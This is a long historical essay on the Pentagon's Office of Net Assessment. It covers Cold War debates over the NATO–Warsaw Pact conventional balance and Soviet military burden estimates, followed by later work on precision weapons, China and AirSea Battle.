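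The State Department's *Terms of Reference* for the review required officials to start from existing foreign policy and look for strategies and forces that would serve current objectives. They could consider how to keep the promise to West Germany but were not asked to judge whether the United States should have made it.

Running the two parts at the same time also removed much of the benefit of combining them. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, Brown acknowledged that the force posture group had been unable to use the net assessment. The group therefore had to compare remedies without the assessment's findings about the problems.

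Carter issued a directive that August. According to *Modest changes in American strategy*, a press report from that month, he wanted American forces in Western Europe to respond faster to an attack and wanted steps to protect their supply lines. Both aims made sense if NATO feared a short war. But nobody could calculate how much improvement would be enough without a set number of days to hold or a set size of attack to hold against.

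### Counting weapons and waiting for reinforcements

NATO was much closer to the Soviet bloc in manpower than in weapons. In 1986 the Christian Science Monitor's *Europe* put the Soviet bloc's advantage in military manpower at about 1.2 to 1. Davis gives a ratio of 2.4 to 1 for main battle tanks in Central Europe. NATO also spent about as much as the Soviet bloc, or more, so critics asked why it got so much less for its money.

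NATO used more of its people to repair tanks, move ammunition and run communications. Barry Posen, a political scientist, argued that NATO should either turn some of this support into fighting units or give itself credit for what the support added. Steven Canby, a defence analyst, thought the extra support would help little in a short war. The value analysts gave it therefore depended on how long they expected the war to last.

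Counting divisions was an unreliable way to compare forces because divisions differed in size and equipment. French divisions, for example, were far smaller than American or German ones. Analysts therefore converted divisions into armoured division equivalents. They gave each type of weapon a score, added up the scores for all the weapons in a division, and divided the sum by the total for an American armoured division.

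In an invented example, a modern tank scores 10 points, and an older tank and a howitzer score 8 each. An American armoured division with 300 modern tanks and 75 howitzers scores 3,600 points. A Red division with 250 older tanks and 100 howitzers scores 2,800, or 0.78 of an American division. If another analyst gives the older tank only 6 points, the Red division is worth 0.64 of an American one. Across 57 Red divisions, the difference between the two estimates equals about eight American armoured divisions.

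The scores could also mislead planners about what to buy. Davis recalls enthusiasts who "proved" that infantry divisions were useless by showing how much they cost per armoured division equivalent. He thought that in some of Europe's terrain light infantry could be worth far more than its score, and sometimes more than armour.

Next, the analysts asked when each division would arrive, and drew build-up curves showing how much force each side would have at the front on each day after it began to mobilise. The Secretary of Defense's office had used this approach since the 1960s. According to Davis, who had worked there, the rule of thumb was that NATO's chances were reasonably good if the Warsaw Pact had less than about 1.5 times NATO's strength across the whole theatre, while a ratio of 2 was quite worrying.

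Suppose Red has 60 divisions and adds 3 a day, while Blue has 40 and adds 2 a day. If both start together, Red has 90 divisions after ten days and Blue has 60, so the ratio stays at 1.5. If Blue starts five days late, it has only 50 by then and the ratio is 1.8. If Blue waits all ten days, the ratio is 2.25. Delay alone can move Blue from reasonable safety into serious danger.

Analysts could produce a similar effect by judging one side more harshly than the other. Davis describes a persistent discrepancy in NATO's estimates, which rated the alliance's own ability to mobilise unready units as poor and the Warsaw Pact's as good. Posen had written about this at length, and Pentagon publications confirmed that many Soviet and East European units were at low readiness. Even with this question unsettled, the build-up curves supported some recommendations, such as storing equipment in Europe and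 mobilising early, but it was much harder to tell from them whether NATO already had enough forces.

### Three to one, and Lanchester's square law

Soldiers have long said that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The rule applies at the point of attack, so a side with only a modest overall advantage may satisfy it by concentrating its forces. Davis imagines 40 NATO and 60 Warsaw Pact divisions spread evenly over eight sectors, or 5 against 7.5 in each. If the Pact added its 20 extra divisions to two or three main attacks, he writes, it could reach local ratios of 2.8 to 3.5.

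His calculation requires the Pact to leave fewer divisions than NATO in the other sectors. If the Pact matched NATO's 5 divisions in each of those sectors, it could send 15 into each of two attacks, a ratio of exactly 3, or 11.7 into each of three, a ratio of 2.3. In general, with *s* sectors, *k* attacks and an overall ratio of *r*, the local ratio is 1 + *s*(*r* − 1)/*k*. At an overall ratio of 2, the Pact could reach 5 to 1 in each of two attacks, which helps explain why the planners worried about that figure.

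If NATO noticed two attacks forming and moved one division from each of the six quiet sectors to meet them, it would have 8 divisions facing each attack instead of 5, and the local ratio would fall from 3 to 1.9. Analysts therefore had to estimate how quickly NATO would detect an attack and move its forces before they could conclude much from the three-to-one rule.

Other analysts wanted a model of how the two sides would wear each other down. Many started from equations that Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, proposed during the First World War for battles in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. If Blue has *B* units that each destroy *b* Red units an hour, and Red has *R* units that each destroy *r* Blue units an hour, then

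d*R*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *bB*² − *rR*² stays constant during the battle. This result, Lanchester's square law, means that each side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, and that the stronger side wins a fight to the finish. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

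With 100 units against Red's 150, Blue breaks even when 100² × *b* equals 150² × *r*, so each Blue unit must be 2.25 times as effective as each Red one. If Blue's units are twice as effective, Red wins with 50 units left. If they are 2.5 times as effective, Blue wins with about 32 left.

Nobody can observe that factor in peacetime. Engineers can measure the range of a gun and the thickness of armour, but the rate at which a crew destroys enemy tanks also depends on its training, its commander, the weather and how much it has slept. The 1973 Middle East war gave analysts some evidence about the equipment, though it might not have applied to a war in Germany. Two analysts who guessed 2 and 2.5 could both defend their figures, yet they would predict different winners.

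Squaring the numbers is also an assumption. Where terrain allows only a few units to fight at a time, strength may be closer to quality multiplied by numbers, and Blue would then break even at 1.5. The three-to-one rule looks generous to the defender by either standard, because a defender who can just hold off three attackers must be three times as effective as each of them under the linear version and nine times as effective under the square law.

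Davis thought such models had become "more obscurational than helpful", although they were still useful for explaining a few ideas. They left out manoeuvre, command failures and the point at which a unit stops fighting. Adding these properly made a model complex and required a lot of data.

### The argument in *International Security*

The political scientist John Mearsheimer brought the question to a wider academic audience in 1982 with "Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe", published in *International Security*. He argued that NATO could deny the Soviet Union a quick victory and turn the war into a long one of attrition, and he expected that prospect to deter Soviet leaders from attacking. This claim was more modest than a prediction that NATO would win. It rested on the three-to-one rule and on the belief that NATO would detect a full mobilisation almost at once and respond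 with little delay. He left air power out of his calculations because he thought it would favour NATO.

Posen (1984), in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, wanted NATO to assess the balance carefully before choosing what to buy. He too was more hopeful than most officials. His model tracked how the front lengthens as an attack advances. A penetration 40 kilometres deep adds about 80 kilometres of flank, which both sides must guard, and the defence holds as long as it has enough troops for the longer line. Richard Kugler, who devised the original model, had used it to illustrate how hard it would be to prevent a breakthrough. Posen used it to draw broad conclusions about the balance, which Davis considered a more demanding use. Posen's result also depended on the credit he gave NATO's support forces and on his lower estimate of how well the Warsaw Pact would mobilise.

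Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, shared some of their optimism but rejected Mearsheimer's rule. He preferred a dynamic model in which commanders slow an attack or give ground when their losses become too high. As the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts, Epstein supported his case with data on past battles collected by the historian Trevor Dupuy. Mearsheimer questioned the data, and Dupuy replied in the summer of 1989 that Mearsheimer had misunderstood them. The editors then closed the discussion. The institute bears Dupuy's name and takes his side, but its account still shows that Epstein and Mearsheimer, who both thought NATO was better off than people feared, could not agree on the main rule for demonstrating it.

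Eliot Cohen, Marshall's former military assistant, objected to the whole approach in "Toward Better Net Assessment" in 1988. Skypek cites the article as a warning against relying too heavily on the number and position of forces. Cohen thought the Warsaw Pact might be able to prepare an attack from a standing start without NATO noticing in time, and he refused to separate military calculations from political decisions. Those decisions matter a great deal for the build-up curves, because the optimists assumed in their ratios that NATO's governments would order mobilisation promptly. A government that hoped to calm a crisis might refuse, even with good intelligence.

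Mearsheimer and Posen answered Cohen in "Reassessing Net Assessment", an exchange published in spring 1989. In the same issue, Mearsheimer defended the three-to-one rule at length, and Epstein defended his own model against him. Cohen had the stronger argument about scope, since politics could invalidate any of the calculations. But an analyst who rejects models must still judge how long NATO would hesitate and how much harm the delay would do, and a model at least lets critics see those judgments.

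Later scholars have tried to keep that advantage while being more honest about the guesses. In *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, Tecott and Halterman divide the work into six steps, from choosing a question and a scenario to testing how sensitive the answer is to its inputs and presenting the results. An analyst can give each uncertain input a range of values and carry those ranges through to the model's answer. The paper does this with Posen's 1991 study of NATO's prospects.

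Davis had taken a similar approach in 1988, and he credits Marshall as a major force behind the effort. He varied warning time, alliances, strategies and even the assumed laws of combat across many war games. Small changes in assumptions often produced drastically different outcomes, and a measure that was critical in one scenario could be almost irrelevant in another. He thought NATO's position was much less bad than the pessimists claimed, but he considered some of the published optimism "outrageously rosy". He worried most about attacks after a short mobilisation. His approach could not produce a single figure for the gap, but it could identify weaknesses that were worth repairing because they led to defeat in many different war games.

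### What the files showed afterwards

Some of the best evidence against Mearsheimer later came from British government files. White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, used them to check Mearsheimer's assumptions, mainly for the British corps in northern Germany.

The files offer little support for the assumption that NATO would mobilise promptly. British intelligence expected in 1977 that NATO might have only one or two weeks' warning, and possibly as little as 48 hours. The Chiefs of Staff thought it would take 15 to 20 days to mobilise the reserves, and the plans for supplying British forces on the continent needed nearly four weeks. NATO's exercises often assumed a much longer crisis. Officials labelled scenarios by the number of days the Warsaw Pact and NATO would each have to prepare, so NATO had 24 days in a 31/24 scenario and three in a 5/3 scenario. White thinks Mearsheimer chose a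 scenario close to 31/24. He adds that Western intelligence had failed to foresee the large Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and that in 1983 it took almost a week to notice that armed Soviet fighters in East Germany were on alert.

White also found that Mearsheimer had placed four British divisions in the front line, where the army planned to put only two, so each of the two would have had to cover about 32 kilometres instead of 16. This correction damages Mearsheimer's argument less than it seems to, because one of the other divisions was a mobile reserve for counter-attacks, which a defender needs when it expects the enemy to concentrate. The fourth division, which was poorly equipped and made up mostly of reservists, guarded the rear.

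Ammunition was a more serious problem. In 1981 the Chiefs of Staff told the government that the British army in Germany could not sustain conventional war for more than four days. Officials had forecast that by 1980 it would have three days' supply of one type of tank round, two and a half days' supply of heavy artillery shells, and two days' supply of Rapier anti-aircraft missiles. With these stocks, the British army could not have fought the long war of attrition on which Mearsheimer relied. Counting divisions or armoured division equivalents would not have revealed the shortage.

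Buying more ammunition did not always increase the estimated number of days NATO could fight. American officials kept asking why, after the Reagan administration had spent so much, NATO still could not fight for thirty days. Davis explains that planners had greatly increased their estimates of how much ammunition the troops would use. For example, an army with 30,000 shells that expects to fire 3,000 a day has ten days' supply. If it buys another 15,000 but raises its estimate to 4,500 a day, it still has ten days' supply.

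White's evidence is too narrow to support his conclusion that the Warsaw Pact would have won even from a standing start. The British corps held 65 kilometres of the front, roughly a tenth, and its stocks around 1980 do not show what the Germans or Americans had, or how long the Pact's supplies would have lasted. White also argues that only war can reveal military capability, which would rule out his own conclusion as well as Mearsheimer's.

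Thomson wrote in 1988 that the West did not know the Warsaw Pact's plans, but some of them came to light after 1989. In a 1964 war plan, the Czechoslovak army was to advance through southern Germany into France, towards Lyon, in little more than a week. In 2005 the Polish government released material from a 1979 exercise in which Pact forces were to reach the Rhine in seven days. Both documents describe the offensive as a response to a NATO attack, with both sides using nuclear weapons. They support the Western belief that the Soviet Union meant to defend itself by attacking on a large scale. They are much less useful for judging a purely conventional war, the kind the professors had argued about. They also do not show whether Polish and Czechoslovak soldiers would have obeyed, which matters because leaving out the East Europeans lowers the ratio of divisions in place from 1.7 to 0.8.

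## 1975 to 1991: what the Soviet military cost

Andrew Marshall wanted to know how long the Soviet Union could go on paying for its divisions in Central Europe, its missiles, its navy and its forces on the Chinese border. If the armed forces took 6 per cent of what the country produced, Soviet leaders could probably keep up the competition for decades. At 25 per cent, they had promised their generals, allies and consumers more than the economy could easily supply, and the United States could wait.

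This percentage, called the military burden, is military spending as a share of gross national product (GNP), roughly the value of everything a country produces in a year. Both numbers were publicly available for the United States. Few people in Washington believed the defence budget the Soviet government published, and Soviet output figures relied on prices set by officials, so the CIA had to estimate both.

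### Pricing forces item by item

Marshall described the CIA's procedure in a September 1975 paper, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) sent to Richard Kaufman of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Analysts listed everything the Soviet armed forces had and did in a year, then gave each item a price. For a warship, they estimated what American firms would charge to build one with the same characteristics and performance. They then converted the dollars into rubles using a ratio that reflected how efficient they thought Soviet shipbuilders were. The procedure produced two totals, one in dollars and one in rubles.

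CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) contains some of the individual prices, for investment in that year's budget:

| Programme | Rubles | Dollars | Dollars per ruble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow's defences against ballistic missiles | 100 million | 165 million | 1.65 |
| Long-range anti-aircraft missiles (the "Tallinn" system) | 200 million | 410 million | 2.05 |
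| Interceptor aircraft | 300 million | 720 million | 2.40 |

If the analysts missed a weapon, both totals were too low. If they overrated Soviet factories, only the ruble total was too low.

Noren writes in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that the CIA calculated Soviet GNP from scraps of information in statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers. The agency found that industrial output grew by 8.6 per cent a year in the late 1950s and 6.7 per cent in the early 1960s. Soviet officials claimed growth was about two percentage points higher.

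Marshall insisted on using the dollar total to compare the size of the Soviet military effort with the American one, and the ruble total to measure its burden. Only the ruble total could measure the burden, because what a country gives up for its military depends on what else the same workers and factories could have produced.

### The revision of 1976

In the mid-1970s the CIA estimated that the military took 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet GNP. Marshall thought 10 to 20 per cent more likely. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, the outgoing director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Senator William Proxmire that the old estimates had been wrong and that the share had been a steady 15 per cent.

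New evidence supported them. CIA analysts had found cost figures in Soviet maritime publications and concluded that large warships, excluding weapons and electronics, cost more than twice as many rubles as they had assumed. Other intelligence suggested that total Soviet military spending in several years had been about double the CIA's estimates. Some of this spending was in categories the CIA had deliberately left out, but Marshall wrote that the difference was too large for those omissions to explain fully.

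The CIA's revision, published in May 1976, raised its estimate for 1970 from 29 billion rubles to between 40 and 50 billion, and for 1975 from 34 billion to between 55 and 60 billion. The estimated defence burden rose from under 8 per cent to between 11 and 13 per cent. The figure for 1975 rose by 62 to 76 per cent, though the revision is commonly described as a doubling. Part of the increase came from a change in definition rather than a correction, because the top of the new range used a broader definition of defence, closer to the Soviet one.

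About 90 per cent of the increase in the ruble estimate came from higher prices and the rest from larger programmes. The Soviet Union had much the same tanks and ships as previously thought, but they had cost it more. This made the Soviet economy look weaker without making the armed forces look stronger. More alarmingly, it also suggested that Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice more for military power than Washington had thought. Noren reports that the revision caused consternation in the administration and Congress, and that confidence in the estimates fell just as the CIA was getting better at counting Soviet forces.

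### Why Marshall wanted a higher figure

Marshall's 1975 paper lists military costs that the Soviet government met outside its defence budget. The education ministry paid 75,000 to 100,000 instructors to give young people military training before they were conscripted. The government put some civilian factories in remote places, partly so that they would survive a war, which made them more expensive to build and supply. Military laboratories had first choice of scientists, whose wages only partly reflected their ability. Factories that made both tanks and tractors reportedly divided their overheads between the two according to wages, which would have shifted some of the cost of tanks onto tractors.

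The CIA had also missed some costs within the armed forces. A review found about 600,000 more military personnel than earlier estimates had included. Marshall's staff thought that ground and air forces in the Soviet Far East cost at least 50 percent more than similar forces elsewhere, because of the climate and the distance from suppliers.

How much of this to count is partly a matter of judgment, because the instructors taught skills that were useful in civilian life and some of the remote factories would have been there anyway.

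Marshall also came to believe that the CIA overestimated Soviet output. A NATO paper reports that American estimates put Soviet GNP in 1967 at about 45 per cent of American GNP. But when officials set prices, goods that customers do not want can count for as much as goods they do want, so an economy may look larger than it is.

In July 1988 the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs asked Robert Gates, deputy head of the CIA, for "a fresh look at the Soviet economic dilemma" (Department of Defense, *Soviet Financial Balance Sheet*, 1988). On 2 August Marshall sent the Secretary of Defense a memorandum titled "Estimates of Soviet GNP and Military Burden" through the same Assistant Secretary.

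The estimates of military spending and total output could both be wrong, and the effects of the two errors multiply. Suppose an analyst estimates that Red spends 60 on its forces and produces 1,000, a burden of 6 per cent. If Red actually spends 150 and produces only 600, the burden is 25 per cent. Correcting only the spending would give 15 per cent, and correcting only the output would give 10 per cent. The corrections add 9 and 4 percentage points separately but 19 together, because spending is 2.5 times the first estimate and output is 0.6 times, which makes the burden about 4.2 times as large (2.5 divided by 0.6).

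Some corrections to military spending also change output. If Red's extra 60 was hidden in civilian ministries, output already includes it, and the burden is 120 out of 1,000, or 12 per cent. If the analysts had priced Red's weapons too low, correcting the prices also adds 60 to output, and the burden is 120 out of 1,060, or 11.3 per cent.

Uncertainties multiply in the same way. If Red's spending could be anything from 90 to 150 and its output anything from 600 to 1,000, its burden could be anything from 9 to 25 per cent. Estimates of the Soviet Union's burden at the end of the 1980s varied even more. Most of them appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. One estimate, 10 to 15 per cent, comes from a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) volume, as reported in the press article *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*.

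| Who made the estimate | Military burden |
|---|---|
| Dmitri Yazov, Soviet defence minister | 3% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader | 9% |
| Scholars writing for SIPRI | 10–15% |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 15–17% |
| Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that favoured a military build-up | 23–25% |

In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (2018), Marshall and Abram Shulsky warned that complex methods can make figures look objective and precise even when the data are poor or perhaps manipulated. They advised analysts to consider the motives of whoever supplied the data. That advice applies to the high estimates too, since the Committee on the Present Danger had as much of a stake in the answer as Yazov did.

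Most of this uncertainty does not affect the claim that the Soviet burden was high. The United States spent about 6 per cent of its output on defence in the mid-1980s, and even SIPRI's range for the Soviet Union is roughly twice that. The evidence for a burden of 25 per cent is much weaker.

A high percentage for military spending may still exaggerate what Soviet citizens gave up. Marshall doubted that taking a ruble's worth of resources out of arms production would produce a ruble's worth of civilian goods. CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* likewise describes persistent obstacles to using such resources efficiently elsewhere. *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, by the CIA economist Greenslade, discusses competing measures of the burden. Marshall thought a cost to one Soviet ministry could be a benefit to another, and that outsiders could not say how heavy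 the burden was until they knew how Soviet leaders perceived it and what they wanted to buy instead.

### Holzman's objection to dollar prices

The dollar totals caused a separate argument. CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put Soviet military activities in 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than American spending. The economist Franklyn Holzman argued in "Are the Soviets Really Outspending the US on Defense?" (*International Security*, 1980) that such comparisons exaggerated the Soviet effort by using dollar prices.

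Soviet conscripts earned very little, but the CIA valued them at average American military pay. If Congress raised American soldiers' pay, the estimated dollar cost of the Soviet army went up even if nothing in the Soviet Union had changed. Countries also tend to use more of what is cheap for them. The Soviet Union had plenty of conscripts and the United States had plenty of advanced equipment, so American prices gave the most weight to the Soviet Union's conscripts.

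In an invented example, Red has 4,000 soldiers and 100 aircraft, and Blue has 2,000 soldiers and 200 aircraft. In Blue's prices a soldier costs 1 and an aircraft costs 10, so Red's forces cost 5,000 and Blue's cost 4,000. In Red's prices a soldier costs 1 and an aircraft costs 40, so Red's forces cost 8,000 and Blue's cost 10,000. Both calculations are correct, although the first shows Red spending 25 per cent more than Blue and the second shows the reverse.

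Marshall had conceded the general point in 1975, but he replied that Americans knew too little about ruble prices to make a reliable comparison in rubles, and that rough attempts at one showed the same trend. He also thought other errors made the dollar total too low. The American figures came from complete budgets, while the Soviet figures depended on what intelligence agencies had observed. Some newer Soviet weapons, such as the BMP infantry vehicle, would have cost far more to build in the United States than the nearest American equivalents. He trusted the trend but had little confidence in the CIA's estimate at the time of the absolute size of the Soviet effort.

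Holzman was right that the dollar comparison could not show which country was making the larger effort. His argument does much less to weaken the case that the military was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, because the CIA calculated that burden in rubles. If advanced weapons were expensive in rubles, dollar prices would understate their cost to the Soviet economy, and the burden would be heavier.

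### Bombers and air defences

Even if the burden was heavy, the United States may not have caused it. Some American strategists thought they could make it heavier through cost imposition, which means provoking a rival into spending its money badly. This works best when a cheap move calls for an expensive response. The Pentagon had faced this problem when it considered defending American industry against nuclear attack. Noren, citing Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, reports that for each extra dollar the Soviets spent on attack, the United States would have had to spend three dollars to protect 70 per cent of its industry, or two to protect 60 per cent.

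Supporters of American bombers hoped to put Moscow in a similar position. A bomber could carry many kinds of weapon and fight in many kinds of war, while the radars, interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles needed to stop it were useful for little else and had to cover one of the longest borders in the world. The Soviet Union kept buying these defences even though they could not protect its cities from American ballistic missiles. Marshall attributed this partly to the memory of the German invasion in 1941 and the influence of the separate Soviet air defence service. On the supporters' view, a new bomber could be worth building even if it never flew in combat, because it would lead the Soviet Union to spend more on air defence.

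The argument depends on what Moscow would have done otherwise. Suppose Blue produces 2,000 and spends 10 on bombers, while Red produces 1,000 and spends 30 on air defences. If the bombers caused all of Red's spending, they are a bargain for Blue, which gave up 0.5 per cent of its output while Red gave up 3 per cent. But if Red would have spent 25 on air defences anyway, the bombers cost it only 5 more, or 0.5 per cent of its output, the same share that Blue gave up.

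Judging by the CIA's figures, the effect seems to have been limited. The anti-aircraft missiles and interceptors in the 1967 briefing notes cost 500 million rubles. Doubled to allow for the later price correction, that is 1 billion, less than 3 per cent of the 35 to 40 billion rubles that CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* gives for all Soviet defence that year. Crews, maintenance and older missiles would add a good deal, but not enough to make air defence the main reason for the Soviet burden. CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending*, which covers the early 1970s, reports that the large air defence programmes of the 1960s were complete, no new ones were under way, and the air defence forces were not growing with the rest of the military. The United States still had hundreds of bombers then.

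The Soviet Union could also have chosen these programmes without falling into a trap. In the 1950s the United States had an enormous bomber fleet, and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded it, was sympathetic to striking first. Soviet planners may have expected anti-aircraft missiles to become cheaper. They may also have trusted missile crews on the ground more than fighter pilots, who were harder to supervise. If they hoped to destroy American missiles in their silos but could not catch bombers that were ready to take off, buying air defences would have made sense. Once the programmes existed, the officers and designers who depended on them had good reason to defend their budgets.

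The timing of Soviet military spending fits poorly with a broader claim that supporters of cost imposition sometimes make, that President Reagan's build-up in the 1980s forced Moscow to spend more. The CIA later estimated that the Soviet military burden stayed between 14 and 16 per cent from 1960 to 1990, and that spending on new weapons was flat from 1975 to 1984. Trachtenberg reports in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that Soviet leaders had capped the growth of military spending before Gorbachev came to power. Spending did accelerate from 1985 to 1987, and Noren leaves open how far this was a response to the United States. By a rough calculation on the blog Nintil, American military spending rose by 62.5 per cent from its low point to its peak under Reagan, while Soviet spending rose by about 12 per cent.

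The CIA did not notice the slowdown while it was happening. It kept predicting growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year until 1983, when it announced that spending on weapons had levelled off. According to Noren, senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon resisted the finding, which came in the middle of Reagan's build-up.

A defender of the policy could reply that Soviet leaders would have cut their forces much earlier without American pressure, so a constant burden may be a sign of success. This is possible but very hard to test.

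Cost imposition can also frighten a rival. At one point the CIA and the Pentagon estimated that the Soviet Union spent 1 to 2 per cent of its output on bunkers for its leaders, which American weapons might have destroyed for far less. Leaders build bunkers because they fear an attack, and leaders who expect one have a reason to strike first in a crisis. An advocate of cost imposition who counted the bunkers only as wasted Soviet money would miss this danger. In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Historians disagree about how seriously Moscow took Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, and some of the more dramatic accounts are probably exaggerated. Even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would be a serious drawback to a policy that made Moscow waste a few billion rubles.

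### What brought the Soviet Union down

By the CIA's later estimates, the military burden peaked at 24 per cent in 1951, when Stalin was still in power and the system was not close to collapse. A burden that had hardly changed for thirty years also cannot by itself explain why the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

The burden of military spending could have mattered more as economic growth slowed. Suppose that Red produces 1,000, spends 150 on its forces, and increases that spending by 4.5 per cent a year, or 6.75. If output grows by 5 per cent, the extra military spending takes about 14 per cent of the extra output. If output grows by 2 per cent, it takes about 34 per cent, which leaves much less for new factories and higher living standards. In 1982 the CIA projected that Soviet military spending would grow by 4.5 per cent a year for the rest of the decade and output by less than 2 per cent.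 The military figure soon proved too high, but output growth did slow.

The armed forces were only one cause of that slowdown. CIA analysts had noticed in the early 1960s that Soviet industry was getting less additional output from its workers and machines. A 1983 CIA study attributed the slowdown to shortages of raw materials, slower growth in energy supplies and congested railways, as well as the priority given to the military. Energy prices fell after 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster, an earthquake in Armenia and several years of bad weather did further damage.

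Noren gives more weight to Gorbachev's policies. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol reduced the government's revenue, and his reforms weakened central planning before markets could replace it. The Hoover Institution dates the end of central control to September 1988, when Gorbachev disbanded the Communist Party departments that supervised the branches of industry. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, uses a model of a dictator and a producer to argue that an economy run by coercion can be stable for a long time, but may collapse when coercion becomes more costly and the dictator loses his reputation for using it. Harrison thinks the facts fit a collapse triggered by the strikes of 1989.

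The military burden could still have contributed indirectly, by giving Gorbachev a reason to attempt reform. He tried to move resources from the armed forces to the civilian economy, and according to a 1989 intelligence estimate in CIA's *At Cold War's End*, further cuts were highly likely. But a government can cut its army without dismantling its planning system, so the burden does not explain the form his reforms took.

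The CIA's reports described the Soviet economic slowdown for decades, but after 1991 critics accused the agency of having failed to show how serious the problem was. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance Cold War* (2018) discusses this charge. In July 1984 the CIA expected growth of 2 per cent a year or less, but it thought economic trouble was unlikely to lead to widespread unrest or significant liberalisation by 1990.

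## 1991 to 2026: the Office's later work, its critics, closure and return

The Soviet Union, the rival the Office had studied for 18 years, dissolved in December 1991. Andrew Marshall ran the Office for another 23 years, and his staff spent much of that time studying the rise of China and the effect of precision weapons on war. Most of their work is still classified, so outsiders have to judge it from a few published studies, the recollections of former staff and the complaints of critics.

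### Precision weapons and the military revolution

The idea of a military revolution came from Soviet officers. In the late 1970s and early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, and other Soviet writers argued that accurate long-range conventional weapons could soon replace nuclear ones for some missions. They described a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors find a target, a command post chooses a weapon, and a missile hits the target within minutes. Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviet writers were right.

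Krepinevich finished *The Military-Technical Revolution: A Preliminary Assessment* in July 1992. He agreed that war was changing fundamentally, but thought new technology was only part of the change. Armed forces also had to combine the technology into working systems, develop new ways of fighting and reorganise themselves. The German victory of 1940 fits this account well. Marshall came to prefer the term "revolution in military affairs", which puts less weight on technology.

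Accuracy mattered so much because it reduced the number of bombs needed for each target. If each bomb has a chance *p* of hitting a bridge, the chance that *n* bombs all miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With unguided bombs that hit 1 per cent of the time, an air force needs about 230 to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit. With guided bombs that hit 80 per cent of the time, it needs two. An air force with 2,300 unguided bombs could therefore attack 10 bridges to that standard, while one with 100 guided bombs could attack 50, so comparing only their bomb stocks would rank them in the wrong order.

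About 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the Gulf War of 1991 were guided. Krepinevich saw that war as an early glimpse of the revolution rather than its completion. He was right about the direction, as the share had risen to about two thirds by the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Office's influence on this change is harder to judge, because any air force that had watched the Gulf War had good reason to buy guided bombs. The assessment dealt with wars between organised armed forces, so it gave little help with the occupation of Iraq, where American troops could hit almost anything they could find but often couldn't tell insurgents from civilians.

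### China and AirSea Battle

Precision weapons favoured the United States only while its rivals lacked them. American forces fight far from home and depend on a few large airfields, ports and aircraft carriers. In the early 1990s Marshall and Krepinevich began to worry that a rival with accurate missiles could attack these instead of building an air force to match the American one. For example, if Blue has 200 aircraft split evenly among four bases near Red, and Red's missiles close two of the bases, Blue still has 200 aircraft but can fly only 100 of them.

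China was the country most likely to do this. In 1988 Marshall and the RAND economist Charles Wolf had led a working group for a government commission on long-term strategy. The group expected China to have perhaps the second- or third-largest economy in the world by 2010, and China did overtake Japan to become second that year. The commission's other assumptions were less accurate because it took for granted that the Soviet Union would still exist.

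The best-known product of this concern was AirSea Battle, a plan for the American air force and navy to fight together within range of Chinese missiles. The two services began work on it in 2009, after war games that the Office had helped to sponsor. Small Wars Journal's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) also links the Office to the concept. In 2010 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments published a detailed version. Krepinevich ran this think tank at the time, and it received much of its income from the Office. In the Center's version, American forces would first survive a missile attack on their bases, then blind the sensors that guided China's missiles and destroy the launchers, some of them deep inside China. Finally, they would cut off China's seaborne trade and prepare for a long war.

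Critics objected that bombing the Chinese mainland could lead to nuclear war, because China might not be able to tell a strike on its conventional missiles from one on its nuclear forces. Army officers also noticed that a plan built around aircraft and ships would favour the air force and navy in the next budget. The Pentagon dropped the name in 2015 and absorbed the work into a broader concept for all the services.

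The episode raises some doubt about Marshall's rule of diagnosis without recommendation. The Office could follow the rule in its own assessments while paying an outside organisation that published a remedy, but a reader in the army would have had trouble distinguishing that remedy from a recommendation by the Office itself.

### Who used the findings

Marshall's former staff member Barry Watts thought the assessments mattered most under Harold Brown and least under Caspar Weinberger. His main evidence was Presidential Directive 59, the 1980 order on limited nuclear options. But that directive also had other sources. James Schlesinger had obtained a presidential order for limited options in January 1974, and a separate Pentagon review of nuclear targeting in the late 1970s contributed. The Office probably strengthened a policy that other officials were already developing.

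The judgement on Weinberger also needs qualifying. In *The Man From ONA*, a hostile 1999 profile in The Nation, the journalist Ken Silverstein wrote that Marshall had helped draft a secret Reagan-era document calling for the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. In 1986 Weinberger also made "competitive strategies" a theme of his department. Marshall had promoted this approach, which set American strengths against lasting Soviet weaknesses, since the early 1970s. Watts may still be right about the assessments themselves, because a Secretary can adopt an adviser's ideas, or ask him to help write a policy, without reading his office's studies.

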